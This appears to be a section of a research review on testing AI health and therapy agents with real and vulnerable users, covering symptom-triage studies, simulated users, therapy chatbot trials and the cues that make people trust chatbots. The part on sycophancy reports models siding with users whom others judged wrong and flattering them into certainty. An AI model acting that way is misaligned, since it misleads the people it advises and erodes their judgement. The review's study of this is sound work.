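Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. All the participants had a full description of the illness but did not necessarily know which parts mattered.

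Two participants described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one wrote that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room and told the other to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Bean said that "very, very small words make very big differences".

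The missing word was important because a sudden onset is one of the main signs of such a bleed. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache began, and GPT-4o could have recovered the missing detail with that one question. Even without it, GPT-4o had enough information to be more careful, because a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of meningitis.

The models also made mistakes that missing information does not easily explain. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed an error and redirected the conversation, so people without medical training can sometimes correct an agent.

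Participants were much less successful at choosing among the models' suggestions. Of the conditions the models mentioned, 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of those participants put in their final answers. Picking from the suggestions at random would have worked nearly as well. An agent could make this choice easier by stating which possibility is the most dangerous and what to do about it, instead of leaving the user with a list.

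Many vulnerable people face a harder task than these participants did, because nobody has written a description of their problem for them. Kraaijeveld and colleagues interviewed Dutch care recipients, who often struggled to formulate questions even for human care providers and search engines. One said of digital services, "I don't know what I should ask, what I can ask". Care professionals added that most of the people they support manage better in speech than in writing. A person who cannot yet put a need into words may need help before the agent can be useful.

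Participants thought that the planned assistant could make this easier by offering a short list of topics, such as money or help at home, and then referring them to a person. A developer would need to check that such a menu works, but the participants' accounts are a good guide to how a test should begin. The evaluator should give participants a situation, or let them bring their own, and let them choose the wording. If the evaluator writes "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" for the man with dementia, the evaluator has already done the hardest part for him. A second group could take the test with a carer beside them to show how much the carer helps.

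### Exam questions and simulated users

Testing the models on exam questions would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for a human doctor. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions on a topic correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated, so an evaluator could not have used the exam to predict which topics would give users trouble. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, and does not require the model to find out what a worried person has left out or to persuade them to act.

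The researchers then repeated the experiment with simulated users. They instructed GPT-4o to play a patient without medical knowledge and had it hold 300 conversations with the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

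Tests with simulated patients didn't reliably show which scenarios real people found difficult either. When simulated patients were 10 points more accurate at choosing the level of care, real people were only two to three points more accurate on average. The two groups' accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, suggest some reasons. They asked 451 people to do 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight, with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 models playing the same customers. The models tended to give all their information at the start and to cooperate more than people did. When the agent made a mistake, the models quietly tried something else, whereas people were more likely to object. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with the simulated customers.

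The best user simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to the human participants, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Except among OpenAI's models, greater general ability did not reliably make a model better at imitating users, so developers cannot assume that the next generation of models will close this gap.

Simulated users may be least accurate for people who already get less attention from developers. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues ran similar shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026). The simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Shopping is very different from medical advice, but evaluators should be at least as cautious about a model that simulates someone with aphasia or little schooling.

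Simulation is still useful for finding failures without exposing anyone to harm. An agent that encourages a simulated patient to stop taking insulin has a real fault, which the developer can fix. But handling 98% of simulated patients well doesn't show how many real patients the agent would handle well.

### A symptom checker that helped

A randomised trial in Germany tested how people use advice from software that has received all the facts. In March 2024, 600 people without medical training read a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. The researchers then showed them advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker, and asked them to choose again.

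| | Correct before the advice | Correct after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Participants did not talk to either system. The researchers obtained the results in advance and showed participants only those. The researchers had given ChatGPT the whole description, so missing information cannot explain why it failed to help. Either its advice was no better than the participants' own judgement, or they did not use it well. In separate interviews, some people were more willing to rely on Ada because they saw it as an approved medical device with a reliable database.

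The researchers chose Ada because it was among the best symptom checkers in earlier tests, so a buyer should not expect the same results from every symptom checker. The trial also does not show that Ada would do as well if users had to answer its questions themselves. Even so, it balances the study by Bean and colleagues by showing that software can improve ordinary people's decisions about care. More than a third of Ada's users still chose wrongly, which suggests that a better agent could improve these decisions further.

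### Newer models and real patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. These should make fewer medical mistakes and may ask better questions. But they may not lead people to make better decisions, because participants left out of their answers about half of the relevant conditions that GPT-4o had mentioned.

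The participants were also acting rather than ill. They were paid £2.25 and risked nothing, so they may have tried less hard than someone with real chest pain, who would also know exactly where it hurt. On the other hand, real patients can be frightened, exhausted or confused. The sample resembled the UK adult population and the scenarios involved common conditions, so the study provides no direct estimate for people with dementia, acute distress or little English. Bean and colleagues recommend starting with scenarios and moving to more realistic tests once agents do well on them.

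Google researchers have since tested agents with people who have real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as the researchers say all the major consumer chatbots do. In the other four, the agent had to gather more information by asking either the standard questions doctors learn or questions it chose itself.

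The four versions that interviewed the user were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that did not. A list of five possible diagnoses counted as accurate if it included the one that the participant later reported from a healthcare provider. The two versions with standard questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that was not significant. A developer could therefore reduce the first of the two losses in Bean's study fairly easily by instructing the model to interview the user before it answers.

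SymptomAI's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask their own questions. However, the researchers could calculate accuracy only for the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis, which would exclude people who use a chatbot because they cannot get to a doctor. About 40,000 people had enrolled, and roughly two thirds never completed a conversation. The study also did not measure whether users understood the list or made a better decision because of it.

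A smaller study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested an agent in ordinary care. In it, 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with Google's medical agent, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the advice might cause harm. None of the doctors had to, and each spoke to the patient straight afterwards to correct any errors.

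AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. This figure may be slightly inflated, because the clinic gave doctors AMIE's list before the appointment, which could have influenced their diagnoses. In a blinded comparison, AMIE's treatment plans were about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

The supervision is a good model for testing agents with vulnerable people, but few such people could have taken part. Patients had to speak English as their primary language and have an account on the clinic's website and a device other than a phone. The clinic excluded anyone who was pregnant or had a mental health complaint. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients fared better for having talked to AMIE.

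*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations with ChatGPT in four countries of the Global South, where people have less access to doctors. In all four countries, the share of high-risk answers rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and the smaller "mini" models gave riskier answers than the full-sized ones. The rise could reflect people bringing more serious problems to newer models rather than the models getting worse. The study also used the scoring rule from *Safe for Whom?*, whose AI judge nobody had checked against experts. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that upgrading the model makes the person and agent together safer.

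Patients also use agents for more than one decision. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients kept diaries for four weeks about their use of language models during medical care. They used the models to understand medical terms, communicate with their doctors, weigh treatment decisions and find comfort. The study had no comparison group and did not score the advice, so it can't show whether this helped. But it suggests other outcomes to measure, such as whether a patient can explain their treatment after an appointment.

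### Therabot

The best-known favourable evidence comes from tests of mental health agents with people who had serious symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), a Dartmouth College team tested Therabot, a language model it had trained on therapy conversations curated by experts. The 210 participants had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and some had more than one condition. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app sent its users daily prompts for the first four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

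Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% from baseline among Therabot users with that diagnosis. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the average change for both groups on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

| | Therabot | Waiting list |
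|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score after 4 weeks | 6.13 points | 2.63 points |
| Fall in depression score after 8 weeks | 7.93 points | 4.22 points |

After eight weeks, people on the waiting list had improved too, by more than half as much as Therabot users. Therabot users improved by 3.7 points more, a smaller advantage than readers would expect from the headline, but one that would still matter to many patients. The improvements in anxiety and in concerns about weight were also significant, at 0.79 and 0.63 standard deviations after eight weeks. By a common rule of thumb, 0.8 is a large effect and 0.5 a medium one.

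A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because the participants knew which group they were in, and those with Therabot received daily attention from an app they had hoped to try. The researchers tried to keep their own contact with the two groups equal, which removes part of this advantage. But, as in other trials with waiting lists, some of the benefit may have come from having something to talk to.

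Staff also read Therabot's messages after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times because of safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,500 in total, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,100 user messages, or one for every eight users. At the same rates, staff at a service with 10,000 users would have to contact users about 2,600 times in eight weeks, for either reason. To know when to do so, they would have to read the agent's replies to about 2.6 million messages.

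The results therefore apply to Therabot with its supervisors, and less to Therabot alone. Michael Heinz, who led the trial, told Dartmouth that no generative agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The results apply even less to a general-purpose chatbot or companion app, which may have neither specialised training nor anyone reading the messages. The participants had volunteered through online advertisements, and about 60% had a university degree. Still, the trial shows that people with clinical symptoms can improve while using a supervised agent. Nearly three quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment.

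### Later therapy trials

Later trials used more demanding comparisons and had mixed results. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a specialised therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires. Both chatbots reduced depression compared with questionnaires alone, and their effects did not differ significantly. Neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The trial was a small pilot, so it may have missed an advantage of the specialised chatbot, but a clinic should ask for evidence of one before paying for the chatbot.

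A trial with distressed university students compared an AI platform with both group therapy and a waiting list. After 12 weeks, students who used the platform had lower anxiety scores than those in face-to-face group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). This is a stronger result than an improvement over a waiting list. It does not show that the platform would match individual therapy or suit older or more severely ill patients.

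The results were less encouraging for pregnant women and new mothers. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a full year. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, notes that about one woman in eight has depressive symptoms around the time of birth. The trial measured the effect of offering access, which is what a health service needs to know because it cannot make people use an agent. A developer would also want to know how much the women used the chatbot, since an agent that people abandon needs different changes from one that they use without benefit.

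The average effect across the field is modest. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review that found some reduction in depression, but the trials were too weak to show whether the AI caused it. The people studied are also often not those in most danger. Of 20 studies of therapeutic chatbots in *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, 16 were aimed at the general population and five at vulnerable or underserved groups, including psychiatric outpatients, children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and older adults.

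A clinic that wants to offer an agent to such a group could run its own trial following the Boston model, with a clinician watching the first conversations live. It could offer the agent to a random half of the patients waiting for treatment and give the other half a workbook and the same number of calls from staff. After eight weeks, it would compare the two groups' symptoms, emergencies and dropouts. If staff had to step in as often as they did with Therabot, the clinic would also know how many staff it needs before offering the agent to everyone.

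## Why users believe what the agent tells them

In the medical test by Bean and colleagues, participants chose among a chatbot's suggestions hardly better than chance. People who cannot judge an answer by its content have to rely on other cues, such as how it sounds, who seems to be giving it, or whether it agrees with them. Researchers study these cues by changing one while keeping the advice the same, so any resulting rise in trust is not earned by better advice.

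A feature that makes all of an agent's answers more believable, rather than only the correct ones, helps users when the agent is right but harms them when it is wrong. This is a bad tradeoff for users who cannot easily recover from a mistake.

### A conversational manner

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who used a highly conversational version of the assistant found the false information more credible than those who used a plainer version did.

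Liao and Sundar trace this to the "negative machine heuristic", the common assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational style weakened that assumption, which removed one of participants' usual reasons for caution without giving them any new reason to believe the claim about ginger.

The experiment also tested ways to restore that caution. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Some of them could choose whether to press it, while the rest had to press it before continuing. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of those with a choice checked the answer. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who pressed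 the button.

More than half of the people who could have checked a health claim with one click did not. Those who did check may have been more doubtful from the start. Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results also cannot show whether the button would reduce trust in correct answers.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people, with help from a chatbot that was right about three and wrong about three. Participants could also search the web or consult other chatbots, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a neutral chatbot or a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to keep talking.

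When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose its answer. Someone who would agree with the neutral version 40% of the time would agree with the warm one about 58% of the time. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for correct answers was almost as large and narrowly missed significance. The simplest interpretation is that warmth made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate, so a warm agent may make more mistakes and persuade more people to accept them.

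Whether participants checked an answer depended far more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never opened one. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere, so a search button may give little help to the people who most need to check. However, Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, when the chatbot's mistakes might already have affected it.

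Checking the chatbot's claims on ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers either. The researchers suspect that people often stopped at the first page that agreed with the chatbot. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Fluency and length

People may also trust a reply more because it is easy to read. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the telemedicine website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI answers, 56% of which the researchers classed as high accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In one, participants rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

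| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who considered the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understanding of the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, with no significant difference between them. Length cannot explain this, because the AI answers were, if anything, slightly shorter. They also scored about the same on a standard readability formula, yet participants found them easier to understand. The doctors had written for a busy website, and their answers show signs of haste. One reply about taping an athlete's fingers contains several typing errors and an unclosed bracket, while GPT-3 answered the same question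 in a few tidy sentences. Participants may have taken clear writing as a sign of good medical advice.

The conclusion that people over-trusted the AI is less secure, because some of the answers labeled low accuracy may have deserved more trust. An answer got that label even if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew they were judging an AI. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

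In another of the experiments, participants guessed correctly only about half the time whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a user cannot rely on a feeling that an answer "sounds like a doctor".

The length of a model's explanation affects how much people believe its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They varied the length of the explanation for 179 of these people. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

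Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Lee and See's terms, they raised trust without improving its resolution. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, a typical participant would have been more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the shortest replies, compared with 50% by guessing.

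The models' explanations left out useful information about how reliable their answers were. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and when a correct answer was compared with an incorrect one, these probabilities favoured the correct one 75% to 78% of the time. The confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so only about 60% of the time. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability, people's confidence followed accuracy more closely.

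The matching did not help participants answer multiple-choice questions themselves, because most knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A patient who doubted an answer but didn't know a better one could still ask a pharmacist.

The team deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Current models would do much better, so a reader who believes them would be wrong less often. But a long, fluent explanation could still make the remaining mistakes hard to notice.

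### A doctor's title and a human face

Many agents have a name, a picture and an occupation, which a developer can change quickly without changing the model. *Effects of communication style, anthropomorphic setting and individual differences on older adults* (Zhong and Ma, 2022) tested how much the occupation matters. In Panzhihua, China, 106 people aged 61 to 84 talked to a voice assistant about diet, exercise and colds. Each person used two versions, both shown as a cartoon woman. One, Xiao Li, had an ordinary job. The other, Doctor Li, had a medical uniform and a card stating her title and workplace. A researcher secretly operated both, playing the same recorded voice and answers.

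On a five-point scale, average trust in the assistant's ability was 3.78 for Xiao Li and 4.25 for Doctor Li, and average trust in its integrity was 3.83 and 4.32, respectively. One participant explained that Doctor Li had "graduated from a medical university and has experience". The half of the group that heard a chattier script, with small talk and encouragement, also rated the assistant's ability higher, at an average of 4.20 compared with 3.83 in the other half.

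Participants tried both characters in one sitting, so some may have guessed which one they were supposed to prefer. Zhong and Ma also did not test whether people would follow bad advice from Doctor Li, though some of the script was questionable. Both characters warned against eating lamb with chestnuts, for example, and Zhong and Ma acknowledge adapting the script to traditional medical beliefs. They recommend a medical character as an effective way to make older people trust an assistant, but this would create over-trust if the assistant lacks a doctor's competence.

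A human face and sympathetic words can also make users trust a chatbot more. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) showed people pictures of a medical chatbot with a human photograph, a cartoon or an abstract icon, and with or without an empathic reply. A more human appearance and empathy each increased trust and willingness to use the chatbot, and each strengthened the other's effect. The participants saw only still images, so the results concern first impressions. They also cite an earlier experiment in which empathy raised trust less when users found it insincere.

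The effect of a doctor's title on trust may also have limits. In their third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants at random that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but their trust in low-accuracy ones did not rise significantly. They may have noticed that something was wrong with those answers, or the experiment may have been too small to detect the effect.

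### Agreement

People tend to prefer advisers who agree with them, even though they ask for advice partly to find out whether they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents side with users. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

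The team then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an agent, over eight exchanges. According to a preprint of the same name by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the agent was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for some participants and as the opposite for the others.

| | Agreeing agent compared with disagreeing agent |
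|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |
| Trust in the agent's competence | 8% higher |
| Trust in the agent's integrity | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

These figures come from comparing an agent that always approved with one that always disapproved. Some participants had presumably behaved well in their conflicts and had good reason to distrust an agent that condemned them. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from liking agreement and how much from resenting criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered adding a neutral agent, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

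Their experiments with written scenarios avoid part of this problem. Participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged the person to be at fault, so an agreeing reply was poor advice by that standard. Participants still trusted the agreeing reply more than a critical one. When they wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read the agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read the critical one.

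In one of these experiments, researchers told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from another person and the rest that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less, especially its integrity, but the agreeing reply changed their opinion of their own conduct just as much. An evaluator who asked only about trust would have wrongly concluded that the AI label protected people from the reply's influence.

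A friendly tone, by contrast, had no significant effect on how right people thought they were, and little effect on trust. This seems to contradict the experiments on conversational manner, but those used factual questions on which most people had no opinion. Someone who has just described a quarrel with her sister already has a view and wants to know whether the agent shares it. If this explanation is correct, making an agent's tone more formal could leave the more harmful problem in place.

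Participants often described the agent that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair". Agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. Flattery from a friend is easier to discount because the friend has an obvious motive. Agents can flatter too, because developers train models partly on ratings from people who like to hear that they are right, but a user may not realise this.

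### Confiding in a machine

Trusting an agent with a secret is different from believing its advice. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy while she typed to ELIZA, but nothing suggests that she expected good advice from it. A person who drinks too much, has stopped washing or cannot read a letter from the bank may tell a machine before telling another person because they don't expect the machine to be shocked.

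The evidence for this is suggestive. *Trust and acceptance of a virtual psychiatric interview* (Philip, Dupuy and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies in which animated interviewers made it easier for patients to disclose symptoms of addiction, depression and post-traumatic stress. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which people were more willing to discuss certain topics with AI than with another person. In Zhong and Ma's interviews, older people readily described their illnesses to the assistant, some in great detail. None of these findings separates the effect of shame from that of convenience or of having a machine available at any hour.

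Shame would explain why people who think of an agent as a machine may doubt its advice but feel safe confessing to it, because they believe a machine has no opinion of them. A more human manner might then make the advice more persuasive and the confession harder. None of these studies tested both effects together, and a service for people with addictions would have good reason to do so before giving its agent a face.

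Confiding in an agent can still lead users to trust its advice too much. Privacy makes it easier for them to ask, but it also keeps them from consulting people who might catch a mistake. Someone who has told only the agent about his drinking cannot ask his wife whether its advice is sensible without telling her too.

Users may be wrong to feel that their conversations are private. An agent will not gossip, but its developer may store the conversation, and a relative may open the app. Zhong and Ma describe their participants' openness as a possible privacy risk and suggest that assistants remind older users to be careful about what they disclose. Such reminders would protect some users but discourage others from talking. A clear explanation, before the conversation starts, of who can read it would let users decide for themselves what to disclose.

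### Who trusts more

Age and education may have little effect on how readily people believe a chatbot. In a study by Philip and colleagues, an animated woman on a tablet followed a script to interview 318 patients at a sleep clinic in Bordeaux about either depression or their use of alcohol and tobacco. Older and less educated patients were more satisfied with the system, but age and education each accounted for only about 3% of the variation in satisfaction.

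Patients' trust scores, however, which measured how credible and how benevolent the interviewer seemed, did not vary significantly with age, education, gender or type of sleep disorder. Less educated patients were less willing to talk to the interviewer again. They may have liked the experience without wanting to repeat it, or given politer answers to questions about satisfaction. A developer who used satisfaction as a measure of trust would have drawn the wrong conclusion about these patients.

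Inexperienced users seem to trust an agent less at first. In Zhong and Ma's study, people who never used digital devices trusted the assistant least, and daily users trusted it most. With the plainer script, people who never used devices rated the assistant's ability 3.25 on average, compared with 4.30 among daily users. The chatty script seemed to close much of this gap, which would mean that inexperienced users' trust is the easiest to raise. But only 11 participants never used digital devices, and just three of them heard the chatty script, so a larger study is needed to test this.

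Some older people distrust agents because of who makes them. *Leveraging Chatbots to Combat Health Misinformation for Older Adults* (Peng, Lee and Lim, 2024) describes design workshops held in December 2021 with 17 Americans aged 50 or over. The participants distrusted technology companies and doubted that governments could regulate them, and their distrust extended to chatbots. They wanted an agent that would teach them how to evaluate information and let them draw their own conclusions.

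Peng and colleagues chose 15 of the 17 participants for their skill at recognising false health information, so the group was not typical of older people. They were also judging chatbots a year before ChatGPT appeared. The workshops still show that older people can be sceptical, and that some distrust has reasonable grounds that better answers would not remove.

People may also use an agent they do not trust, so low trust offers limited protection. Ouyang and colleagues cite a Chinese survey of people with healthcare needs in which 61.7% were willing to try diagnosis or treatment involving AI, but only 43.5% trusted the diagnostic results.

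There is less evidence about children. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers reported having serious conversations with AI instead of people. This shows that many teenagers confide in agents, but not whether they believe the replies more than adults do. Researchers could easily adapt experiments such as the one with the warm chatbot for fifteen-year-olds, using harmless questions and explaining the experiment afterwards. With seven-year-olds, they would first have to find out what the children think the agent is.

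Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to a flattering agent. They tested whether demographics, personality and familiarity with AI changed its effects, and found few differences. In one experiment, the agent increased people's sense of being right more if they had a more positive attitude to AI. These results make it harder to dismiss over-trust as a problem of gullible people. But the participants averaged 38 years of age, and those who discussed their own lives talked about relatively minor conflicts because the team wanted to avoid causing distress. The results therefore don't rule out a much stronger effect on someone in a manic episode.

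### Over-trust and its cost

On this evidence, age and little schooling are poor predictors of how much someone will trust an agent. But over-trust also depends on how well the agent serves that person. In the earlier illustration, the nurse received a correct answer 93% of the time and the man with dementia 77%. If both believe the agent is right 90% of the time, the nurse trusts it slightly too little and the man trusts it far too much.

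Agents can widen this gap by answering some people less accurately. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that earlier models did this with users who had little education. If those users trust an agent as much as everyone else does, they over-trust it. A trust survey would not reveal this, because their scores would look normal.

Vulnerable users may also be less able to catch an error. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who knew more about chatbots and AI were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check its answers more often. Older participants tended to know less about them, but the relationship was weak, and many older people will know more than younger ones. This knowledge, which people can acquire, is a better guide than age to who needs help.

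Vulnerability therefore seems to matter mainly because the agent's answers are worse for vulnerable users and its errors are harder for them to catch and do them more harm, rather than because these users are more trusting. That conclusion is weakest for people whose condition directly affects their judgement. Zhong and Ma accepted only participants who seemed to have normal cognition, and none of these experiments focused on people with dementia or psychosis. Such people may trust agents more than others do, or some may suspect that agents are part of a plot. Until researchers test this, developers can at least avoid adding to the risk by not giving the agent a doctor's title and by testing whether it will disagree with a user who is wrong.

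## How trust changes over weeks and months of use

An agent's chatty manner or doctor's title can raise trust within a single sitting. But many people use the same agent every day for months, gaining experience of its answers, forming habits and sometimes becoming fond of it. Any of these can move their trust closer to or further from what the agent deserves, so a measurement from the first day soon goes out of date.

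### Why repeated use is different

Users can correct their trust through experience only if they find out which answers were wrong. A woman who has an agent rewrite her letters will notice if it gets a name wrong, but she may never learn that its advice about her tablets was bad, because a dizzy spell has many possible causes. Suppose the agent is right 99% of the time on everyday requests and 75% of the time on combining medicines. After three months and 200 everyday requests, she has found two mistakes and begins asking about combining her tablets with the same confidence. She drew a sensible conclusion from everything she saw, but she overestimates the agent's accuracy on combining medicines by 24 percentage points.

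Long-term studies of chatbot users have mostly measured loneliness and dependence, so there is little evidence on how often people carry trust over from easy questions to hard ones. An evaluator could test this by giving one group two weeks of easy tasks with the agent. That group and a group of new users would then do the same hard task, with a harmless error in the agent's answer. If the experienced users missed the error more often, the easy tasks had made them less careful.

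Affection may also make users more forgiving of an agent's mistakes. In a 2020 paper on teams of people and robots, Ewart de Visser and colleagues proposed that good interactions build up a store of goodwill, which they called relationship equity, and bad ones use it up. In this theory, people forgive a mistake more readily when the partner has built up plenty of goodwill than when the partner is new. This is useful among colleagues, since one error need not end a good partnership. But a user's goodwill toward a conversational agent may come from months of jokes and sympathy, while the mistake concerns a medicine. Because the paper offers a theory about robots, it gives a reason to look for this pattern in chatbot users but no evidence that it occurs.

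Users also tell an agent more as they get to know it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a study that followed social chatbot users over time and found that their trust and self-disclosure deepened together. An agent that remembers what users disclose can give better advice, for example by taking into account that someone is on blood pressure tablets. It also becomes harder to replace, since the user would have to repeat the whole story to a new agent or a new doctor.

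Meanwhile, users may lose other sources of advice. If a man stops ringing his daughter with questions, she may stop asking how he is. He then loses her help and the second opinions that might have exposed the agent's mistakes.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran one of the few large experiments on daily use, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and also assigned topics, which were open, personal (such as what the participant felt grateful for) or impersonal (such as how history shaped technology). OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the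 team preregistered its main questions and paid participants $100 each.

The outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

| What differed | Who decided it | Difference after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | Researchers, at random | Slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use |
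| Personal instead of open topics | Researchers, at random | Slightly more loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use |
| More minutes a day | Participants | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less time with people |

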